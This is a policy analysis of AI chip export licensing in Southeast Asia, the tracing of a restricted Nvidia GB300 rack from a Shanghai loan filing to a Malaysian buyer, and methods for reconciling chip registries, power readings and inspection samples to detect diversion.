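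The requirement covers exports to the five countries, re-exports from elsewhere and transfers within them. It applies to BIS's categories 3A090 and 4A090. Patel and colleagues explain that a data center chip falls in the most restricted part of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is above 4,800. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and even Nvidia's older A100 exceeds the threshold.

BIS reviews applications case by case. According to National Law Review, the criteria include the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the export controls of the buyer's country work, and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS. A buyer's chances therefore depend partly on its government. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption of approval for the United Arab Emirates under a separate rule from July 2026. Holland & Knight adds that deals there need no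 license if they involve only certain preapproved entities. Of the rules that remain, this exemption is the most similar to the VEU idea, though it approves companies rather than buildings.

For American-owned buyers, suppliers file monthly reports instead of getting a license. Each report is due on the first business day of the next month, so a shipment on 10 December 2026 would have to appear in the report due on 4 January 2027.

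Nothing in BIS's explanation of the five-country requirement makes the name of a building a condition. Under the general rules, an application gives the name and address of the recipient and the end user, and a license covers only the deal that the application describes. The address could be a head office. BIS can attach conditions to a license, including one that names a site, but it decides this case by case. (A supplier also has to look into the data center and its customers under the remote-access control in the same rule.)

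Applicants must give more detail about quantity than about location. According to an August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade rules, applications for AI chips must include a purchase order and the total TPP of each item. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the order. The November rule amended this part of the regulations, so some details may have changed.

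Neither these requirements nor the monthly reports include serial numbers. An application could hardly include them, because the buyer may apply months before the chips are made. The supplier would have to send them after packing the servers. Adding that step would identify each chip under a license for 2,000 chips and provide the first entries in a chip registry.

### The pause in shipments and Malaysia's response

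Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. For new shipments, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause deliveries of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. The article doesn't give the length of the pause or the number of servers affected.

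On 30 November, Malaysia's deputy trade minister told parliament that the government had directed local data center operators to follow the new US rule if they use chips made on processes of five nanometers or below. The US rule, however, selects chips by computing power. An A100, which is made on a seven-nanometer process, needs a US license but falls outside the directive as The Rakyat Post describes it. A Malaysian registry built on the directive would therefore leave out some chips that BIS controls.

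The trade minister also urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. For new sales, BIS will receive much of this information in license applications, but US law generally keeps those applications confidential. The US government, rather than Malaysia's, could therefore hold the best record of who bought the chips in Malaysia.

When Malaysia's trade ministry introduced its export permit in July 2025, it said it was still reviewing whether to add AI chips to the national list of strategic goods (Taipei Times, 2025). A year later, the chips were apparently still not on the list, since the WTO's (2026) entry for the measure describes them as "unlisted strategic goods" that need a license for export. This may be what The Rakyat Post means when it says Malaysia admits to having no specific law against physical re-exports, although exporting the chips still requires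 a permit.

BIS has given the five governments other reasons to help. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter license rules or a lower standing in the US export control system.

### One shipment and two sites

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 2,000 H100s for site A in Johor and also runs site B near Kuala Lumpur. Its supplier's license application includes the purchase order and the chips' combined TPP, about 32 million. Suppose also that BIS approves both sites in the license and requires the chips' serial numbers when they ship. The November rule doesn't require either step, but a permit that ties chips to a site would need both.

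When the server maker packs the order, it sends BIS 2,000 serial numbers, and the chip record lists the chips as in transit to site A. The site record still shows only planned capacity. Once the chips are installed, the chip record needs their confirmed location, and the site record needs another 2.4 MW of installed power. If the hall isn't ready, the chips go to a warehouse instead. The site record then correctly shows no new load, but the chip record will be wrong if someone marked the chips as installed on the delivery date.

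A few months later, 20 chips fail and the company sends them to Taiwan for repair. It needs a Malaysian permit to export them, and the 20 replacements may need new US permission unless an exception applies, because the original license covered only 2,000 chips. The site ends up with the same number of chips and the same load, but 20 serial numbers have changed, so an owner who reports only totals will leave 20 wrong entries in the chip record.

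The company then moves 600 chips from site A to site B. Both site entries should change by 0.72 MW, and the 600 chips should get a new address. But US export rules define a transfer within a country as a change of end use or end user, so a new restricted use can count as a transfer even if the chips stay put. If the company keeps the chips and serves the same customers, the move is not a transfer, and the company must tell BIS about it only if its license requires it.

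| Event | Site record | Chip record | Should both change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| License approved | Planned capacity at site A | Model and quantity | Yes, though there are no serial numbers yet |
| Servers packed | No change | 2,000 serial numbers in transit | No |
| Chips installed | Site A gains 2.4 MW | Location becomes site A | Yes |
| Twenty chips replaced | No lasting change | 20 old numbers leave and 20 new ones arrive | No |
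| 600 chips moved | Site A loses 0.72 MW and site B gains it | 600 new addresses | Yes |
| A customer gets a new parent | Customer entry changes, if there is one | User entry changes, if there is one | Yes, although no chip moves |

The company's total stays at 2,000 chips, so an official who checks only the total will not notice the move. An inspector at site A would find 1,400 chips and might suspect diversion, even though the other 600 are in a building that BIS has approved. Nvidia's tracking software might detect a move over this distance, but not one between neighboring halls.

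How many addresses are wrong at any time depends on how often the owner has to report. If it moves $m$ different chips a month and files an inventory every $T$ months, the average number with an outdated address is

$$E = \frac{m \times T}{2}$$

If an owner moved 600 chips every month and reported its inventory every six months, as under the AI Diffusion rule, an average of 1,800 chips would be listed at the wrong address, and 3,600 just before each report. With monthly inventories, the average would be 300. The separate notice of transfers within a company would have kept the number lower still, if owners filed it promptly.

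A better design would use one notice for both records. The company would name the two sites and list the 600 serial numbers before the move, and the system would subtract the chips from site A and add them to site B in one step. It could also reject the notice if site B had no approval or too little power. Staff at site B would scan the serial numbers to confirm the arrival. If only 590 chips arrived, the official would know within days which 10 were missing.

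Moving the chips to Singapore would be easier to detect, in principle, because it would require both re-export permission from BIS and an export permit from Malaysia. If only one government received an application, the two could find the discrepancy if they shared and compared their files.

### Who pays and what the permits cover

Licensing each sale takes more work as orders become more frequent. An operator that buys chips every month could need 12 licenses a year, when one site approval could cover all the purchases. Site approval takes more work at the start because officials have to study the building and its customers. It also lasts longer, so officials need to inspect the site later to check that the approval is still justified.

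When BIS repealed the AI Diffusion rule, it also repealed the exception for small orders. Most other exceptions are unavailable in the five countries, according to National Law Review. A Thai university that wants one server with eight H100s therefore appears to need a license, as does a company that wants 10,000 chips. Exempting small orders carries a risk, because a smuggler can place many of them. Patel and colleagues made this point about the limit of 1,699, although they expected notices to BIS to leave more of a paper trail. A registry of serial numbers would make small exemptions safer, since officials could add up the orders later.

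American companies in the five countries don't need licenses, but they must still file reports. The exemption saves BIS a great deal of work and gives the companies an advantage over local competitors. That advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about possibly restricting American companies' data centers abroad.

The license records also begin with new deals. Chips that reached Malaysia before 19 November 2026 have no application on file, and an owner that keeps them for the same use has no reason to submit one. Most of the chips in Bloomberg's count for Megaspeed are in this group. A government that wanted complete records would first have to inventory the existing chips.

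The rules reach many chips made outside the United States. Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over the chips because they depend on American technology. National Law Review notes that a covered chip stays under the rules after a foreign company builds it into a server. But the rules don't give BIS a record of the chips that Huawei makes and sells within China.

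The largest gap is in the United States, where no export permit applies. By the figures Richardson and colleagues used, more than half of the world's computing capacity is there, and only about 24% is both abroad and held by foreign owners, including China's. Licenses for non-American buyers in the five countries can cover only part of that 24%.

Some export rules depend on domestic shipments. In January 2026 the Federal Register published conditions for selling certain AI chips to China. One condition limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS can check that ratio against the seller's accounts, but it has no registry that would show whether the chips shipped for American use are still in the country.

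## A rack traced to Shanghai and how records can be matched

Export records usually end with the first buyer. In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters traced a rack of restricted Nvidia chips backward, starting with its serial number, which they found in a Chinese loan document. Within three days the manufacturer had matched that number to a sale in Malaysia.

### From a loan in Shanghai to a sale in Malaysia

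The rack is a GB300 NVL72, the 72-GPU type that Amazon has been buying. It stands about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Jensen Huang once claimed these racks were too big to smuggle. Exporters need a US license to send one to China.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which carries Bloomberg's report of 27 November, states that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao offered the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The bank's filing gave the rack's serial number, and Bloomberg reported that the rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a large data center in Shanghai. The reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which returned the manufacturer's name, Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology, and a model name matching its GB300 rack.

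Such racks reportedly cost $3 million to $4 million, so one would not normally secure a $14 million loan. The bank probably took other equipment as collateral too, unless the rack was worth far more in China.

Gigabyte at first declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack, citing company policy. In a public statement on the evening of 29 November, it said that the number belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer at the end of 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *彭博追查GB300流入中國大陸 技嘉：相關流程完整且合法合規*. At a press conference the next morning, Gigabyte said that the rack did not belong in Shanghai and that the company couldn't explain its presence there. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* adds that Gigabyte believes it later sent the same customer small quantities of additional equipment. Gigabyte did not name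 the customer but said it would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of their agreement.

### What nobody has shown yet

Gigabyte's match shows that the serial number is genuine and that the company shipped the rack to Malaysia, but not that the rack is now in Shanghai. *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞* (黃, 2026) reports that Gigabyte could not yet confirm that the rack was there and had asked the customer for proof of where the equipment went. The company was presuming the customer innocent for the time being, according to *出貨馬來西亞伺服器機櫃樣本出現上海 技嘉：GB300出口符規定* (聯合新聞網).

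A borrower could in principle have copied the number from a rack somewhere else. That seems less likely than the borrower having the rack, because a bank can send someone to look at its collateral. Still, no outside inspector has reported seeing the rack.

If the rack is in Shanghai, nobody has explained how it got there. The Malaysian customer may have sent it to China or sold it to someone who did, or it may have been stolen. Shanghai Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent Nvidia hardware to the site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

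It is also unclear which government issued the export permit that Gigabyte says it obtained before shipping the rack. DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) describes the permit as American, but the US did not generally require a license for AI chips going to Malaysia until November 2026. Gigabyte may have needed a US license for a reason specific to this customer, or the permit may have been Taiwanese. If Gigabyte did apply for a US license, BIS already has the customer's name on file.

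### Loan records for up to $270 million of equipment

In the same week, Reuters described a much larger set of financing records after reviewing dozens of filings in a credit registry run by China's central bank. The registry tracks equipment that companies use to secure loans and other financing. According to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, companies linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, listed up to 764 AI servers and modules valued at $270 million, along with $31 million of networking equipment. Reuters could not reach Huang for comment, and Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

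Up to 512 of the servers appear in five leases that Century Litong, a server rental company, arranged between May and December 2024. Four of the leases list the Shanghai data center as the location. The other 252 items are "modules" that a different company pledged to Ping An Bank for a $70 million loan in April 2026. The filing for that pledge lists no location.

The records do not establish whether any of these servers contain chips barred from export to China, or how and when the equipment entered the country. One lease comes close to identifying the chips. It describes 128 servers with eight GPUs each, 1,024 in total, and a computing power of "989 PFLOPs". An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the figure matches about 1,000 H100s. However, the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, has the same speed, and Nvidia could legally sell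 it in China until October 2023. The speed therefore suggests a family of chips but can't show whether the sale was legal. A model name would have narrowed the possibilities, and a serial number would have let the server maker look up the exact product.

One inventory lists more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network cards at the Shanghai site. Nvidia's own H100 servers have roughly one of these cards per GPU, so 10,000 cards could connect around 10,000 GPUs, but 512 servers with eight GPUs each contain only 4,096. Some of the cards may be spares or belong to other kinds of server, but the site may well hold more AI chips than the leases cover, since companies only register the equipment they borrow against.

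The $270 million could also be too high. The Straits Times explains that the figure is the value of the assets in the financing arrangements, which are not necessarily distinct purchases. If a company finances the same servers twice, they count twice, and an outsider can't detect the duplication without serial numbers.

### Why the loan record was more revealing

A bank that lends against a rack wants to know exactly which rack it has a claim on and where it is, so that it can seize the rack if the borrower stops paying. It also wants other lenders to see the claim, because a dishonest borrower might pledge the same rack twice. In 2014, a trading group at the Chinese port of Qingdao turned out to have pledged the same metal to several lenders. The borrower also has a reason to give accurate details, since it could lose the loan over a mistake.

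Gigabyte had no such reason to follow the rack after the sale. Its records cover the original recipient and the export procedure, according to peoplenews.tw's *技嘉AI風暴1》輝達AI伺服器從大馬流入中國？*. Those records would look the same if the rack had never left Malaysia. The company is only now tracing what happened after the sale, and it has promised to publish what it finds.

Smugglers benefit from vague customs declarations. Bloomberg found a record of an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025. The recipient was Shanghai Kezhan, another company with hardware at the same data center. The goods were listed on the customs document as "storage chassis", but under the product code for computing servers. The price was $264,108 per unit, which implies about 42 units. That is too much for a storage chassis but within the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips. These details raise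 a reasonable suspicion, but they don't identify any individual machine.

The Chinese financing records vary in how far an investigator can follow them:

| Record | Place | Serial number | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan filing for the GB300 rack | Shanghai | Yes | Manufacturer, model and, with Gigabyte's help, the first buyer's country |
| Shanghai Kezhan's papers for 32 H200 servers | Shanghai | No | A model name with Gigabyte's prefix |
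| Four of Century Litong's leases | Shanghai | None reported | Number and declared value of the servers |
| Loan filing for 252 modules | Not given | None reported | Number of modules and name of the lender |

Only the filing with both a place and a serial number led back to a sale. The serial number confirmed that Gigabyte made the rack, and the place showed that it might be in the wrong country. A filing without a serial number doesn't show which sale the equipment came from.

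Loan records can't replace a chip registry, because they leave out every chip a company bought with its own money. They may also become less useful now that borrowers know foreign reporters read them. But they are an inexpensive source for an overseer who has a list of serial numbers. If BIS had such a list, an official could have looked up the loan filing's serial number and found the buyer's name within seconds. Bloomberg had to ask Gigabyte, which still hasn't named the customer publicly.

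A facility registry in Malaysia would probably never have included this rack. It needs at most about 142 kW, less than a third of the European reporting threshold, and the customer may have kept a sample machine in an office or laboratory. A chip registry would have listed the Malaysian customer in late 2025. If that customer had then sent the rack to China without reporting the transfer, the entry would have stayed wrong until an inspector asked to see the rack or someone found its number elsewhere.

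### Matching two records

Reconciliation means matching records for every chip, as Bloomberg and Gigabyte did for one rack. The most useful fields to compare are the serial number, model, site, owner and date.

| Field | Gigabyte's record | Shanghai loan record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The rack's number | The same number | Match |
| Model | GB300 rack | GB300 rack | Match |
| Site | A customer in Malaysia | A data center in Shanghai | Different |
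| Owner | The Malaysian customer | Shanghai Shuoyao, the borrower | Different |
| Date | Late 2025 | November 2026 | About a year apart |

The serial number connects the two records. The product model helps catch typing errors, since a mistyped serial number will often belong to a different product or to none.

Two records can list different sites or owners without contradicting each other if their dates leave enough time for a move. An official should then look for a sale and an export permit dated between the two records. If both exist, they explain the difference, and the official can update the registry. No such documents have become public for the Shanghai rack.

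The serial number in the loan filing identifies the rack, not its 72 GPUs. The GPUs are on 18 removable trays of four, and an owner can replace a tray when it fails. A chip registry would therefore need to record which chips are in each tray and which trays are in each rack. Otherwise an inspector could find the right rack without noticing that someone had replaced some of its chips with older ones.

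### A balance for a whole market

An overseer can use the same records to account for all the chips sold in a country:

$$S = \sum_i R_i + W + X + U$$

Here $S$ is the number of chips sold, $R_i$ the number registered at site $i$, $W$ the number in declared storage, $X$ the number recorded as exported or scrapped, and $U$ the unexplained remainder. The numbers in the following example are invented.

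| Entry | H100s |
|---|---|
| Sold | 50,000 |
| Registered at site A | 20,000 |
| Registered at site B | 18,000 |
| In declared storage | 8,000 |
| Scrapped | 1,000 |
| Unexplained | 3,000 |

The official should not report all 3,000 chips as smuggled, because some may be on a truck or in a repair shop, and some buyers may not have sent in their forms. The official should sort the 3,000 serial numbers by last recorded holder. If the chips belong to 500 different buyers, late paperwork is the likely cause, and the official could start by sending all 500 a reminder. If 2,900 belong to one buyer, the official should visit that buyer.

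Sorting and reliable totals both require serial numbers. Suppose 1,000 serial numbers appear on both site A's and site B's lists. The totals in the table would stay the same, but the two sites and the warehouse would have only 45,000 different chips, not 46,000, so the true remainder would be 4,000. An official who received only totals could not discover this.

The balance also depends on the area it covers. If the 1,000 scrapped chips went abroad for recycling, they belong under exports until the recycler confirms that it destroyed them. If a foreign buyer repaired them instead, another country would have 1,000 working chips that the records list as scrapped.

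### What a power meter can add

A power meter at site B gives the official a number that doesn't depend on anyone's list of chips. At 1.2 kW each, 18,000 H100s should draw 21.6 MW at full load. Suppose the meter reads 12 MW, which is enough for 10,000 chips at full load. The other 8,000 may be idle, perhaps because the operator is waiting for customers, or they may not be there.

If the meter serves only the chips and their servers, it takes at least 10,000 chips to use 12 MW, so at most 8,000 can be missing. If other computers share the meter, they use some of the 12 MW, and more than 8,000 chips could be missing.

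Even if every chip is there, the official can't be sure how many are working. A chip that is switched on but idle still uses some power. Suppose each idle chip, with its share of the server, draws a quarter of its full power. Then a reading of 12 MW would fit a site with all 18,000 chips in place, about 7,300 of them working and 10,700 idle. The reading would be the same if 10,000 were working and the other 8,000 were switched off or in another country.

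The official also needs to know which equipment the power figure covers. In their section on monitoring electricity, Scher and colleagues put the power consumption of an H100 at 700 W, which covers only the chip. At that rate, 18,000 chips would draw 12.6 MW, and a reading of 12 MW would nearly match. The 1.2 kW figure includes the rest of the server and other supporting equipment. A meter for the whole building would also include the cooling, so the expected reading would be even higher. An official should therefore ask for the wiring plan before comparing a register with a meter.

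An operator's activity log can also be compared with its electricity use. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips do and then shows that it has too few chip-hours left over for a forbidden training run. If site B averaged 12 MW over 30 days, it had enough electricity for 7.2 million chip-hours at full load. If its log showed all 18,000 chips fully busy for those 30 days, the total would be almost 13 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to explain where the extra electricity came from.

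None of these comparisons can distinguish a switched-off chip from an absent one. For that, someone has to go to the site and look.

### How many serial numbers to check

The inspector doesn't have to find all 18,000 chips. A random sample can be enough, as with CNAS's spot checks. If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, the probability that 300 checks include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

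Three hundred checks work about as well for a list of 2 million chips as for one of 20,000, so it makes sense for an overseer to check one long list rather than many short ones.

If 8,000 of site B's 18,000 chips are absent, five checks are enough for about a 95% chance of finding at least one absent chip. The inspector should still do all 300 checks to estimate how many chips are absent. About 133 of the 300 would be absent, and the estimate would usually be within about 1,000 chips of the true number.

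If all 300 sampled chips are where they should be, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missing. But 1% of the 46,000 chips at the two sites and in storage is 460, nearly 29 times the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 16 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 7,900 of the 46,000, or one in six.

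The calculation also assumes that the inspector picks each chip separately, so the 300 serial numbers should come from all over the list, even though the inspector will have to walk much further. Reading every label in four racks would give 288 serial numbers in a morning, but if chips disappear a whole rack at a time, this is a sample of four racks. With 1% of the racks missing, four racks picked at random have only a 4% chance of including a missing one.

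### Sales records in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement on superintelligence, from November 2025, would apply this method to entire countries. Everyone with a cluster above the 16-chip limit would have to declare it to their own government. The government would also collect the previous few years' sales records from chip companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro, and compare them with the declarations. A company that had bought 5,000 chips and declared none would be an obvious one to visit.

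Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could spot-check limited samples of the sales data instead of reviewing complete records. A government would probably find this easier to accept, because full sales records would reveal a great deal about its companies and perhaps its armed forces.

Officials would start with the largest clusters, finding those with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest. By day 10 they would rely heavily on sales records, because smaller sites are harder to see from above. For international verification, Scher and colleagues rate supply chain tracking as very useful for clusters of every size down to 16 chips, but they rate satellite and aerial images that highly only for clusters of 10,000 chips or more.

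Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programs will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is plausible for Nvidia chips, which all have a first buyer, but a record of the first sale may not identify the current owner. They also think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Most of those chips presumably have a recorded first sale outside China, so matching records would lead investigators to a buyer who no longer had them, and the investigators would still have to find out where the chips went. Until Bloomberg found the loan filing, records for the Shanghai rack would also have shown only a sale to Malaysia.

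The draft treaty would require documents to support the other entries in the balance. The treaty body would have to approve each transfer in advance, and inspectors could watch it. Owners could not salvage or resell parts of a scrapped chip without permission. In the invented example, the 1,000 scrapped chips would leave the balance only after the treaty body had certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues are also stricter about the remainder than an export-control office might be, because they argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The remainder in the example is 3,000 of 50,000 chips, or 6%. An export-control office might accept that for a few months while it waited for late forms, but the treaty body could not wait that long. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100s could perform $10^{24}$ operations, the treaty's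 limit for a training run, in 11.7 days, so 3,000 could do it in about four.

### When matching fails

Two records can agree because the same company wrote both. If the operator of site B fills in both the facility registry and the chip registry, it will enter 18,000 chips in each, whether or not they are there. Gigabyte's inquiry has some of this problem. 黃 reports that the company is comparing its internal systems with customs documents. But an exporter supplies the information for its own export declaration, so these records should agree whatever the customer did later. The other evidence Gigabyte has asked for will come from the customer whose conduct is in question.

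Better evidence comes from someone with different interests, such as the power company, the landlord, the importing country's customs office or a lender. Gigabyte has also introduced new checks. 聯合新聞網 reports that the company can trace three to four levels of a customer's shareholders, asks data centers for details of the customers in their rental contracts, and will send engineers to assess sites. Of these checks, the site visits could help most with matching records, because an engineer can read the serial number off a rack.

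The same weakness is harder to fix in a treaty. A state that controls both its chip factories and its register of clusters could leave the same chips off both lists, and a spot check of its sales data would not reveal the omission. Scher and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers and on interviews with people such as data center technicians, who may know about an unlisted building.

Chips without a first record are another problem because they don't affect the balance. Suppose site A has 5,000 chips that nobody registered. They are missing from both the sales count and the site count, so the unexplained remainder is still 3,000. Checking serial numbers from the sales list won't find them either.

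The remedy is for an inspector to check in the opposite direction as well, by picking chips at random from the data center floor and looking up their numbers in the sales list. Financial auditors check a company's stock both ways, going from the list to the shelf to find missing goods and from the shelf to the list to find unrecorded ones. If 5,000 of the 25,000 chips at site A were unregistered, each pick would have a 20% chance of finding one, and 14 picks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Bloomberg went from machine to record when it started with a machine in Shanghai and searched for its sale.

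Some trade records are too vague to match to specific servers. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes an investigation by the research firm WireScreen into a company that advertised 80 B300 servers, with 640 Nvidia GPUs in total, to Russian buyers. Trade data show that the company had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian firms over the past three years. But the data don't identify who made the processors, and WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. Without a model or serial number, the shipments can't be tied to the advertised servers, and the advertisements alone don't prove that the company had those servers.

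Lists from different dates can create a discrepancy where nothing is wrong. Suppose site A's list is from 30 September and the warehouse's list is from 31 October. If 3,000 chips left the warehouse for site A on 15 October, they are on neither list, and the difference in dates accounts for the entire unexplained remainder in the example. If the chips had instead gone from site A to the warehouse, they would be on both lists and could hide a real loss of the same size. An overseer can avoid both errors by asking for every list as of the same day, with chips in transit still on the sender's list.

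If the rack did go to China, someone could have moved it at almost any time between late 2025, when Gigabyte shipped it, and November 2026, when the bank filed its documents. Truthful location reports every 90 days, as in the draft treaty, would have narrowed that period to about three months.
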